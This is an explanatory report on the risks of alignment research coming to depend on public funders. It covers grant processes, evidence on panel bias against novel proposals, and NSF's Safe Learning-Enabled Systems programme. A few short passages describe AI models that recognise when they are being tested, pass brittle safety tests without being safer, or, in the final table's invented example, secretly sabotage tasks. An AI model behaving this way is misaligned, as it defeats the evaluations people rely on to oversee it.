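# Risks of Handing AI Safety Research to Public Funders Too Early

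## What it means to hand alignment research to public funders

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems, including ones more capable than people, do what their developers and users intend. For most of the field's history, a few philanthropic foundations and private donors paid for much of this research. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a data-based history on the forum LessWrong, the largest of them, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), became the field's first big donor in 2015. Public funders, meaning government bodies, mostly arrived after 2023, when Britain and the United States set up national AI safety institutes.

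Developers train a modern AI system until it scores well on some measure, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda from DARPA, the US defence research agency, distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the measure does not capture what people wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns something that works in training but fails badly in a new situation. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) thinks today's training and control methods will probably be insufficient for future systems.

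People confuse alignment research with near-term safety and trustworthy AI. Near-term safety is work on failures of systems in use or close to use, such as self-driving cars. Trustworthy AI is a broad policy label that covers reliability, fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. A programme with that label may include a lot of alignment research or hardly any.

### Why parts of the field are immature

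An immature subfield is a line of research that lacks agreed methods, agreed standards of success and a pool of qualified reviewers. Parts of alignment fit that description, partly because experts do not agree on what the problem is. UK AISI leads an international research fund called the Alignment Project, and the advisers it quotes for the fund emphasize different things. Shafi Goldwasser, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls approaches that seek provable guarantees fundamental. Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist and neuroscientist at New York University, looks to cognitive science. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, wants technical work to clarify how severe the risks are. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon thinks that even making the objectives concrete will take a lot of research. Their differences do not stop them from advising the same fund, but they would probably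 rank proposals differently.

Progress is also hard to check. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, describes the science as "nascent" on its programme page, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, with many isolated demonstrations of unsafe behaviour and fixes that may work on one family of models but not another. Many tests are brittle, and developers can train a model to pass them without making it safer. DARPA adds that a capable system may learn to recognise when it is being tested. A good score therefore may not mean that a safety method works.

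Subfields differ a good deal in how easily an outsider can measure their results. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model and how it produces the model's behaviour, has results that can be tested. A researcher who claims that an internal mechanism causes a decision can switch it off and see whether the decision changes. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts roughly 34 papers on the subfield's main techniques in 2020 and 657 in 2025. This growth reflects attention more than success, and DARPA still finds that many interpretability methods show only correlation and do not scale to larger models and more varied uses. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents through topics such as decision theory, has far fewer results that an outsider can measure. A referee can check its proofs, but there is no agreed way to establish that a theorem about an ideal agent is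 informative about a real neural network. The *Genealogy* records almost nothing in the subfield after 2021 except the 2024 decision of its founding organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to move from technical research to communications and policy, though papers on the subject still appear. Agent foundations is a good example of an unorthodox agenda, a research programme whose assumptions or methods most reviewers in the nearest established field do not share.

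### How funders decide on a grant

Coefficient Giving's staff find most projects through their own research rather than through applications, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). One grantmaker investigates the people and the plan. A typical grant then needs active sign-off from only one other person, according to Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The post's example is a first grant of $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved it 12 days after the first conversation.

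Some private funders also choose projects through rounds or open competitions, as governments do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn and a second donor finance, asks part-time recommenders to evaluate applications in rounds. Its main 2026 round closed on April 22 and produced recommendations on September 30. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up together, runs open competitions, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports 11 winners from more than 100 proposals. Other private funders seek out their own projects, and a researcher they have never heard of may never be considered. Manifund notes that Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, does not answer most proposals, and that the Astralis Foundation takes no unsolicited requests.

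A public grant goes through more hands. At the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research across most of the sciences, the NSF guide for applicants sets out roughly these steps:

1. NSF issues a call for proposals, the document in which a funder says what it will pay for, who may apply and how it will judge the bids. Applicants have at least 90 days to respond, and their organisation must hold a federal registration.
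2. A programme officer, the NSF official in charge, checks each bid against the rules and may return one that breaks them without review.
3. The programme officer chooses expert reviewers. They write separate reviews, or meet as a review panel (a group of experts who score proposals for a funder), or both. They judge intellectual merit and "broader impacts", the possible benefit to society.
4. The programme officer weighs the reviews against the rest of the portfolio, including work that NSF already funds, and recommends an award or a rejection.
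5. A division director approves the recommendation. NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months.
6. A grants officer checks the finances and the terms, and NSF generally makes awards to universities within 30 days of the recommendation.

If every stage keeps to those figures, about ten months pass between the call and the award. Researchers submit an average of 2.3 proposals for every award they win, so many apply more than once. The grant cycle is the whole sequence of call, deadline, review, award, project and renewal. Some funders reject every proposal that scores below a set level, called a funding line. NSF gives its officers more discretion, and a proposal with top marks from every reviewer can still go unfunded.

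NSF recently gave its program officers even more discretion. *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), an NSF staff memo written after a 43-day government shutdown and deep staff cuts, lowered the minimum number of reviews from three to two. It also allowed an NSF employee to write one of the two in rare cases, and allowed officers to recommend an award without any panel discussion. COSSA, an association of social scientists, dates the new rules to December 15, 2025 in *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. Older sources that describe NSF panels as making the decisions are now somewhat out of date.

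### Four kinds of public funder

NSF is a research council that takes proposals from across the sciences and relies on researchers outside the agency to judge them. UK Research and Innovation is the British counterpart. This model prevents any single official's taste from deciding what gets funded. It works less well for a young subfield, because the outside researchers usually come from the nearest established field.

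Other agencies give far more power to a programme manager, an official who shapes a funding programme and, in some agencies, chooses projects personally. DARPA and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) work this way. One convinced official can back an idea that a panel would have marked down, but that support may end when the official leaves. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports £59 million for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, almost four times the size of the Alignment Project at its launch in July 2025.

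A state AI institute does its own research and also funds research by others. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and can test leading companies' models before release. It also runs a £5 million Challenge Fund, paid for by the UK government, which grants up to £200,000 to each AI security project. Such an institute knows the subject better than a general research council can, but it also has its own agenda, and its staff may have to judge proposals that compete with their own work.

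A standards body writes technical standards and methods of measurement. The American one is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST influences research less through grants than by defining what counts as a good test, which matters a lot because alignment researchers have not settled that question.

The categories mix in practice. NSF's *AI Forge* describes a programme that NSF and DARPA developed with the center at NIST to fund university research on interpretability, control and robustness for national security. According to DARPA, eight AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the research challenges at a workshop in January 2026. Universities could respond afterwards, but *Announcing the Next Phase of AI Forge* asked each for a single reply authorised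 by a vice president for research or someone of similar rank, so a lone researcher with an unusual idea would have had to persuade the university first.

### When a handover comes too early

A handover happens when a subfield's survival comes to depend mainly on public instead of philanthropic money. Taking a public grant is not itself a handover. If two members of a ten-person research group are on a government grant and reviewers misjudge the renewal, the group loses two people and carries on. If eight are on the grant, the same mistake probably closes the group, and its members will have been choosing questions to please the reviewers for some time already. Most of the risks come from this dependence.

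The organisation that pays for research need not be the one that selects it. Open Philanthropy once recommended $5 million for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. NSF, a public agency, was to select the researchers and pass the philanthropic money on to them.

Three tests give "too early" a usable meaning. The first is whether competent reviewers exist outside the group that founded the subfield, since a funder with conflict-of-interest rules cannot simply ask the founders to assess one another. The second is whether someone who does not share the founders' assumptions can check the results. If not, reviewers have little to go on except reputation and similarity to work they already know. The third is whether other funders would remain if the public money stopped.

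The most important test is probably whether other funders remain. While they do, even a subfield with poor reviewers and results that can't be checked can take public money fairly safely, because a bad funding decision would end a project, whereas without other funders it could end the subfield.

Interpretability does well on these tests. The field produces hundreds of papers a year, which suggests there are plenty of possible reviewers. Experiments can confirm or refute at least some of its claims, and private funders are active (Schmidt Sciences ran an interpretability call in 2026). Agent foundations has few possible reviewers, its claims are hard to check, and little private money is dedicated to it. One small fund for the neighbouring topic of corrigibility, which concerns AI systems that accept correction, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, according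 to Manifund. The same government programme could therefore be harmless for interpretability but too early for agent foundations.

### How much money is involved

Philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing very fast. The figures below for British public funding come from the science ministry's spending plans (DSIT, 2025) and cover financial years starting in April.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure covers |
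|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn expected | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Thirteen private funders in Manifund's digest, added up | about $566m | about $1.85bn expected | AI safety broadly, with some double counting |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m | £60m planned | The whole institute, including its own staff and testing |
| ARIA | £184m | £220m planned | All fields of science |

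On October 24, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, without stating a period. In the United States, AI Forge is offering awards of about $1.5 million over one year. Some contributions are far smaller. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports on four Canadian projects at up to $165,000 a year.

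None of the totals in the table covers alignment research alone, and the difference can be large. Transformer counted about $12 million in Open Philanthropy funding for technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, while Open Philanthropy now reports $168 million for that year across technical safety, security and fieldbuilding.

The *Genealogy* argues that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That claim relies on itemised grants, leaves out donors' overall totals, and is hard to reconcile with the table. The five largest public sources it names add up to about $309 million over several years, less than Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2025. Given how steeply private giving has risen, the public share of the whole field may well have fallen in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, has also moved from public to privately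 funded work. He now leads Resolution, a new alignment organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient, which is roughly two years of the institute's planned budget.

The field as a whole has not been handed over to public funders. A subfield still could be, because private donors spread their money unevenly and a single government programme can exceed all other funding there.

Handing alignment research to public funders too early can harm the subfield in six ways. Cautious reviewers may rank its most original proposals below the funding line. Researchers may drift towards near-term safety, where results come sooner and are more obviously useful to officials. A large sum for work labelled "trustworthy AI" may dilute the subfield by attracting newcomers who rename what they were already doing. Delays may harm the research because AI models can change several times within one grant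 cycle. Politicians may redirect or stop the money for reasons unrelated to the research. An unorthodox agenda may die out because it has no funders left, even though nobody has shown that it was wrong.

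## How review panels score unfamiliar proposals

Public funders that rely on outside experts have to combine several opinions into one decision, and many do it by averaging scores. Much of the research on how well this works comes from medicine, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) distributes more than $30 billion a year, mostly through review panels. There seem to be no comparable experiments on alignment proposals, so the evidence has to come from other fields.

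### From several opinions to one decision

*Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) describes how NIH reviews applications. Each application goes to a panel of about twenty researchers who cover its topic. Before the panel meets, two to five members with relevant expertise read the application thoroughly, write critiques, and score it overall and on significance, innovation, approach, investigator and environment. These members open the discussion at the meeting and can change their scores afterwards. Then the rest of the panel scores the application. NIH averages the overall scores and funds applications in order of average score until the money runs out. Officials depart from that order only about 5% of the time.

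In the years up to 2008, NIH panels rejected roughly 40 to 50% of applications on the preliminary scores alone, without discussing them. If the few assigned readers did not understand a proposal, the rest of the panel was unlikely to prevent its rejection.

Suppose five reviewers score two alignment proposals from 1 to 10, where 10 is best and the funding line is 7. (NIH scores run from 1 for exceptional to 9 for poor.) The first proposal extends a familiar method and gets 7, 7, 7, 8 and 7. The second starts from assumptions that divide the panel and gets 9, 9, 4, 8 and 4.

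| Way of combining the scores | Familiar proposal | Contested proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Median | 7 | 8 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest score | 7.0 | 7.0 |

When proposals are ranked by mean score, the familiar one wins and the contested one falls below the line, although three of the five reviewers scored it above the line. When they are ranked by median, the contested one wins. The two tie under the last rule in the table. *Applicants as reviewers* reports that a German foundation used this rule when it let applicants review one another. The reviewers' opinions are the same in every row, so a funder that decides by the mean has taken a position, perhaps without noticing, on how much a strong objection should count against strong support.

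Discussion probably puts contested proposals at a further disadvantage. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, ran two field experiments inside real grant competitions at a leading research university, with more than $250,000 in awards at stake. They recruited 369 evaluators from seven universities to judge 97 projects, for a total of 761 evaluator-project pairs. The researchers showed evaluators other people's scores, varied whether those scores were higher or lower than the evaluator's own, and let the evaluator revise. Evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. In their written reasons, evaluators who had seen lower scores concentrated on finding weaknesses, while those who had seen similar or higher scores wrote more about matters such as their confidence in their own judgement.

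To apply this to the example, suppose each reviewer who gave a 9 lowers their score by two points and each who gave a 4 raises theirs by one (these sizes are invented). The scores become 7, 7, 5, 8 and 5, and the mean drops from 6.8 to 6.4. The reviewers now agree more, but the proposal is further from being funded.

The experiment tested exposure to scores, which is simpler than a live argument among colleagues. Evidence from real meetings suggests a modest effect in the same direction. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026), which surveys this literature, cites a large set of panels in which discussion moved about one application in ten across a notional funding line, more often down than up. Discussion also does not reliably make panels more consistent with one another. When two randomly formed panels scored the same 65 proposals, their scores after discussion agreed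 no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores.

### Why panels prefer a likely success

Besides the problem with averaging, reviewers may be answering a different question from the one the funder cares about. Suppose one project is certain to produce research worth 8 units, and another has a 10% chance of producing 100 and otherwise produces nothing. The second is worth 10 on average, so a funder that wants the most research for its money should choose it. A reviewer who asks which project is likely to succeed will give the first top marks and the second close to the lowest. Three of NIH's five criteria (approach, investigator and environment) measure feasibility and the likelihood of success.

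The risk looks different to someone funding many projects. Twenty of the safe projects produce 160 units. Twenty independent long shots produce 200 on average. They beat 160 about 61% of the time and produce nothing about 12% of the time. An official who has to defend the programme to a legislature might reasonably worry about that 12%, but a panel that scores proposals one by one does not weigh it against the higher average.

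However, the long shot is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 8%. If the chance is 5% rather than 10%, the project is worth 5 units and the panel is right to prefer the safe one. Reviewers probably can't reliably tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance in an agenda that hardly anyone has tried. A low score for a long shot might therefore reflect timidity or good judgement, and this ambiguity affects nearly all the evidence on whether panels treat novel work unfairly.

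### What happened when researchers tested novelty directly

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports the most cited experiment, which took place in a grant competition at a US medical school. The team worked with the school's administrators on a call for new ideas about an endocrine disease, which drew 150 short proposals. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators and gave each a randomly assigned block of 15 proposals, for 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was reviewing.

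A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords. The researchers then measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of medical papers.

Overall, more novel proposals got lower scores. On a straight-line estimate, the expected score fell by 2.67 points (standard error 0.64) from the least to the most novel proposal. The actual relationship was not a straight line, because scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals and the penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth.

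The published version is more cautious than the working paper. In 2012, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, reported a uniform penalty: each additional standard deviation of novelty lowered a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150. In the version published four years later, the penalty applied mainly to the most novel proposals. The novelty estimate there used only 689 of the 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, because the researchers had detailed background data only on applicants from the host university. With about 14 evaluations per proposal, 689 pairs amount to roughly 50 proposals, so the most novel fifth might contain only ten or so. The experiment is well designed, but that is a small number of proposals to support such a widely repeated result.

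The experiment also found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own research, with a difference of about one point between the closest and the most distant evaluator. Random assignment makes this result more secure than the one on novelty, since the researchers could compare different people's scores for the same proposal. They think experts notice more flaws. When they re-ranked the proposals using only the closest experts' scores, the average proposal moved by 32 places. Choosing the reviewers may therefore matter as much as anything the panel does later.

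Boudreau and colleagues favour the view that novel proposals scored low because reviewers misread ideas that do not fit what they already know. The penalty for novelty remained after they controlled for the applicants' publications and citations and for features of the proposals such as length. In the working paper, they estimated that doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of the penalty. But they could not observe how good the proposals were, and they say they cannot rule out that very novel ideas are worse on average.

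### Do novel proposals split the panel?

The contested proposal in the example lost because its reviewers disagreed. If original work usually loses for this reason, funders could fix much of the problem by giving proposals some credit when reviewers disagree, and many scientists seem to want this.

Carson and colleagues asked biomedical researchers who had won NIH funding to rank projects as a funding official would. Each participant saw four projects at a time, with real titles and abstracts from NIH grants and thirty invented reviewer scores for each project. Carson and colleagues had assigned the scores by an experimental design, so they could work out how much weight participants gave to the average score and to the spread.

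Participants would accept an average 0.1 points lower for one more unit of variance. In the example above, the contested proposal's scores have a variance of about 5.4 and the familiar proposal's about 0.2. At that rate, the extra variance makes up for roughly half a point, more than the 0.4 points between the two means, so these scientists would probably have chosen the contested proposal. Participants whose field was closest to the project liked disagreement most. This is a little surprising, since close experts were the harshest scorers at the medical school, but a reviewer can criticize a proposal's details and still want to fund work on the field's open disputes.

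Applying the participants' preferences to scores from this and earlier experiments would change about 5% of funding decisions, and applying the closest experts' preferences would change about 10%. A second group of participants chose portfolios of projects under a budget. They dropped projects that divided reviewers when the researchers cut the budget, and added few back when the researchers raised it. If real agencies behave the same way, a temporary budget cut could do lasting damage to research that divides reviewers. However, these choices were hypothetical, and nobody checked whether the projects that scientists preferred would have produced better research.

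Wang tested ways of choosing among rejected machine-learning papers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes reviewers' scores even for papers it rejects, so those scores can be compared with the papers' later citations. Wang took 10,625 rejected papers from 2017 to 2024 and compared rules for choosing which to accept if the conference had extra places. Choosing the papers with the highest mean scores worked best. For one number of extra places, those papers ended up 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than papers with a single unusually enthusiastic reviewer. Papers with a lone enthusiast did about as well as papers chosen at random, which counts against golden tickets, which let one reviewer push through a proposal that the others would reject. Papers whose scores varied widely did not clearly beat a random choice either.

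A lone score of 9 may therefore be mostly noise. An earlier study, *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, examined 227 biomedical grants and, according to Wang, found no link between disagreement and later citations. But the sample included only the funded proposals among 2,063 applications, and those with one passionate supporter and several sceptics had probably already been rejected.

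Novelty also probably does not cause much disagreement. Reviewers at the medical school consistently gave novel proposals lower scores, and did not disagree about them more than about other proposals. Perceived risk may be different. In an experiment that Wang cites, 605 experienced reviewers gave more scattered scores to descriptions of riskier research. But if the medical school is typical, a very novel proposal is more likely to get 6, 6, 5, 6 and 6 than 9, 9, 4, 8 and 4. Combining the first set of scores differently would not help the proposal, because none of the reviewers was enthusiastic.

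### A funder that asked for risky research

All of this might matter less if a funder clearly told its panels to take risks, as the European Research Council (ERC) did from its founding in 2007. The ERC described its mission as high-risk, high-gain research, gave panels full control over selection, and offered grants that averaged about €2 million over five years. Up to 2013, it funded about 4,400 of about 43,000 applications.

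In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) compared successful and unsuccessful applicants by how novel their earlier publications were. Applicants with a record of highly novel work were less likely to win funding. This held even among applicants who had written some of the most cited papers in their fields, which makes it harder to argue that the panels were just rejecting weak researchers. The penalty was larger for early-career researchers. In a later version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) report that the penalty was also larger for applicants at less prestigious institutions.

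The study measures applicants' past papers, so it reveals little about their proposals. A researcher with a novel record might have sent in a conventional proposal, or the reverse. Some of the result may also be due to panels taking short cuts because they had too many proposals, a claim from the study that Science|Business reports. Still, the ERC is the closest thing to a test of whether leaders' good intentions change what panels do, and those intentions do not seem to have been enough.

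Results from elsewhere are mostly similar. Veugelers and colleagues review studies of a Swiss programme for breakthrough research and a French scheme for new areas. Scientists inclined towards novel work were more likely to apply to the Swiss programme but less likely to win. They also applied more often to the French scheme but did no better than other applicants. In Australia, an analysis of more than 18,000 proposals found that more interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to be funded. Programme officers can be cautious too. NSF once ran a programme for high-risk research in which its officers could make awards without outside review, and they routinely spent only a small part of the money available.

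### How much depends on who happens to review

A proposal near the funding line may win or lose because of who happened to be on the panel. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, estimated how often this happens. They obtained every panel member's score for 2,705 proposals submitted to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in 2009, of which the council funded 620. To simulate a slightly different panel, they drew scores at random from those each proposal had received, with repeats allowed. They did this many times and checked how the rankings changed.

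The same method can be applied to the two proposals in the example. Any five scores drawn from the familiar proposal's 7, 7, 7, 8 and 7 average at least 7, so it always reaches the line. Five scores drawn from the contested proposal's 9, 9, 4, 8 and 4 reach the line about 44% of the time, so although it lost, it would have had a fair chance with a slightly different panel.

In the Australian data, 59% of the funded proposals lost in some of the simulations that reused the panels' scores. Only 9% of all proposals won every time, and 29% won some of the time. One proposal's rank ranged from fifth best to last in its panel. Larger panels were more consistent, and Graves and colleagues thought that panels of 11 were probably worth the extra cost. Their method may understate the role of chance because it reuses scores from people who heard the same discussion. They expected two fully independent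 panels to disagree more.

The remaining 61% of proposals were rejected every time, and that figure may matter more than the 59% for an unorthodox agenda. A borderline proposal could succeed by chance next year, but one that every reviewer marks down will keep failing. Reviewers can also be consistent and wrong. If everyone on a panel misunderstood agent foundations in the same way, the panel would still score as highly reliable under Graves and colleagues' method.

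### What the scores predict

There is good evidence that NIH panels can predict, to some extent, which grants will be more productive. Among 137,215 research grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008, a score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. These figures compare applicants with similar publication records, previous grants and institutions, so the scores reflected more than applicants' reputations. The difference was larger for the biggest successes, at 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%. This would be surprising if panels systematically failed to recognise important work.

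Fang and colleagues (2016) drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They looked only at the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, the range where most funding decisions now happen, and found that scores poorly distinguished the productive grants from the rest.

Both results can be true. The average grant in the full data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Fifteen per cent of that average is about 44 citations, a difference that is meaningful across thousands of grants but nearly useless for choosing between two. Among 6,873 heart, lung and blood grants that Wang mentions, choosing the better-scored of two grants would identify the more successful one only about 52% of the time, where success meant a paper in the most cited tenth. Panels seem able to recognise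 proposals with serious flaws but much less able to rank the sound ones.

These studies also follow only grants that were funded, so they leave out the rejected proposals, where novel work would be. If a panel rejected a brilliant proposal in 1995 and nobody else funded it, there are no citations to count. The closest thing to a test came after the financial crisis, when stimulus money let the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute fund 165 grants that had missed its cutoff. Per dollar, they earned about as many citations as 458 grants that had cleared it. This suggests that the exact cutoff doesn't matter much, but it cannot show how proposals near the bottom would have done.

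Citations are a doubtful measure of novel research. Before their ERC study, Veugelers, Jian Wang and Stephan found that highly novel papers take longer to gain recognition, appear in less prominent journals and get more of their citations from other fields. NBER's *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016) summarises the work as a warning about short citation windows. This weakens the case for panels and, equally, the ICLR result against lone enthusiasts, which relied mainly on citations over two years.

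### The case that reviewers like novelty

The strongest contrary evidence comes from journals. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied 27,323 manuscripts submitted to 49 biology and physics journals, including those that were rejected. They measured a manuscript's novelty by how unusual its combinations of cited journals were. The most novel fifth had an acceptance rate 5.9 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth, a sizeable advantage given that the average rate was 32%.

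Papers with mostly conventional references did even better, and the most conventional fifth had a 19.9-point advantage over the least conventional. A paper can be both novel and conventional if it contains one surprising combination in an otherwise ordinary reference list. Journals apparently want new ideas that fit into an existing literature. In the pooled data, mainly editors favoured novelty. Reviewers' recommendations had no strong connection with it, but editors were more likely to send novel papers out for review and more likely to accept them when reviewers were equally enthusiastic. An editor has about as much discretion as an NSF programme officer, so unusual proposals may have a better chance with the officer than with the panel.

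A journal also judges finished work, while a grant applicant usually has a plan and perhaps some early data. Teplitskiy and colleagues discuss a theory that novel ideas do well when their supporters have results that can persuade a sceptic. Teplitskiy made the same distinction in the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022), which notes that novel ideas may still face disfavour at earlier stages. The journals study is good evidence that scientists do not dislike novelty as such, but weaker evidence about how they treat untested ideas.

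A difference in acceptance rates cannot by itself settle whether decisions were biased. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) studied 10,416 borderline submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR. Among papers with equal reviewer scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. Bias could explain this gap, but the senior researchers who make the final decisions also read the papers and might have noticed real differences in quality. If they had held outsiders to a higher standard, the outsiders' papers should have done better afterwards, whether accepted or rejected. Ibrahim and colleagues found no reliable sign of that across 27 tests of citations, novelty and later publication. They still do not rule out bias, because the gap was almost entirely among papers whose authors had already posted them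 online under their names.

Nobody has done the same for novel grant proposals, mainly because most rejected proposals leave no public record. The experiments so far show fairly convincingly that panels give very novel proposals lower scores, but we don't know how many of those scores were mistakes. I put some weight on both explanations, bias against novelty and lower quality. Quality alone doesn't easily explain why the ERC penalized novel researchers with excellent records, but the success of NIH's top-scored grants would be surprising if panels missed most important work.

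### Who would review an alignment proposal

Suppose someone asks a research council to fund work on how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, a central problem in agent foundations. The subfield's founders cannot review one another, so the panel would probably include a machine-learning researcher, a theoretical computer scientist, and perhaps a logician or an economist who studies decisions. The machine-learning researcher is likely to ask what experiment would test the idea, and the theorist may want to know which known open problem it solves. Both questions are fair, but the applicant may not yet be able to name such an experiment or problem.

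An interpretability proposal would have a much easier time. The applicant can show early results on a real model, and such evidence seems to help novel papers at journals. But its reviewers would be closer to the work and, going by the medical school experiment, somewhat harsher about its details. They would be harsher on every proposal in the subfield, so this affects the choice between two interpretability proposals less than the choice between interpretability and something else. If a mixed panel has experts score proposals from a crowded subfield and outsiders score those from a small one, the scores are not directly comparable.

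The medical results may not apply to alignment panels. The evaluators were all medical researchers, and they agreed that curing the disease would be good. An alignment panel may include people who doubt that AI systems more capable than humans pose the problem a proposal addresses, and they will give it a low score for significance however good the method is. Boudreau and colleagues also warn that their evaluators differed from one another about as much as people in neighbouring subfields do, which is less than people in separate fields do. Their measure of novelty counts new combinations of existing keywords, so it would miss much of what is unusual about agent foundations, where the unfamiliar part is the choice of problem.

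On the other hand, the conditions that produced the penalty at the medical school are probably stronger in alignment. The penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals, and an unorthodox agenda would nearly always be in that group. The medical school's reviewers did not know who the applicants were, but most funders show reviewers the applicant's name and record. A researcher from a small nonprofit with few journal papers may therefore also lose points for their affiliation and record.

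Any rejected applicant can cite the medical results to claim that the panel punished novelty, even if the proposal was bad. An average penalty across many proposals cannot show that a particular agenda deserved money, and some critics of agent foundations understand it well. If a panel objects that an agenda has no way of finding out whether it is wrong, that is a criticism of the work, and the applicant should have an answer.

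Under recent changes, NSF officers can recommend awards with two reviews and no panel discussion. This removes the stage where negative scores spread from one reviewer to the next, but it also leaves more to luck. If an officer picked two of the contested proposal's five reviewers at random and averaged their scores, only three of the ten possible pairs would put it above the line, while the familiar proposal would pass with any pair. An officer who reads the proposal and is confident enough to overrule a 4 could do better, but one who knows little about alignment probably won't.

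A private grantmaker is no wiser than a panel member, but applicants can try several private grantmakers. If one person with the views of a randomly chosen reviewer decided alone, the contested proposal would have a 60% chance of being funded. If three such people at different foundations decided independently, the chance that at least one would fund it would be about 94%. In practice the chance would be lower, because alignment's private funders know one another and share many opinions. More weak proposals would also be funded this way. A subfield that comes to depend on a single public programme loses those separate chances and has to persuade one panel year after year.

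## What the US National Science Foundation's AI safety programme asked for and funded

In February 2023, NSF opened its $20 million Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, with $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The programme is probably the closest thing to a test of whether a public call for proposals shifts research towards near-term safety, because a donor worried about advanced AI helped to pay for it. A year earlier, people interested in alignment had also made predictions about how NSF would use such money.

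### What people predicted in 2022

Those predictions concerned a different NSF programme, the Convergence Accelerator, which was asking the public to suggest topics for 2023. In *Action*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Murphy (2022) asked readers to coordinate their responses in favour of AI safety. The idea came from Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who wrote in an email Murphy quoted that a similar campaign had led NSF to choose disinformation as a topic for 2021, which brought in $9 million, some of it for her own research. She expected money for AI safety to attract new researchers, and she thought that even a failed campaign might make NSF's programme managers more sympathetic to the subject.

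A commenter called Larks doubted that the money would reach the right work. Larks argued that private donors already had more money than they could give to good applicants, and that they paid it out faster. Larks also thought NSF's reviewers might be well qualified but understand little about the problem, and that the grants would then go mostly to academics in related fields who could describe their existing work as safety research. But Larks accepted that NSF funding could raise the field's prestige.

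Another commenter, Habryka, thought NSF's involvement would probably do more harm than good. Habryka had spoken to several people in alignment and related organisations who had taken government money, and believed they all regretted it because the money had distorted their research. This is weak evidence, since Habryka named no people or projects.

Murphy suggested asking NSF to fund only something concrete, such as mechanistic interpretability. Murphy thought such empirical work would have less room to go wrong than theory.

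### What applicants had to write

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) covers a good deal of alignment. Its list of failures that developers must prevent includes "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to goal misgeneralisation. NSF invited methods for interpreting "the internal logic of learned models" and for changing that logic directly. General-purpose models that other people build on were eligible. NSF also conceded that it may be impossible to verify safety for every possible input, so it accepted evidence from realistic but pessimistic test conditions.

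NSF ruled out projects that would improve safety only by improving performance on standard tasks. This presumably stopped some researchers from presenting accuracy gains as safety work. It also ruled out research on defending systems against adversaries.

Each proposal had 15 pages to describe the project, with separate sections under four fixed headings. NSF would return it without review if any of the four was missing. Reviewers also used the headings as criteria, alongside intellectual merit and broader impacts. The table gives invented answers for two projects.

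| Heading | What NSF wanted | A self-driving car | A deceptive AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | The parts of the system, including those that learn, and why they are suitable | A vision model that detects pedestrians | A language model that writes software as an agent |
| Rationale | A precise or measurable safety property for the whole system, in plain language | The car never comes within a metre of a pedestrian | The agent secretly sabotages fewer than one task in 1,000 |
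| Safety Plan | The conditions under which the property holds, and a partly or fully automated way to check it | Daylight and dry roads | The agent cannot tell a test from real use |
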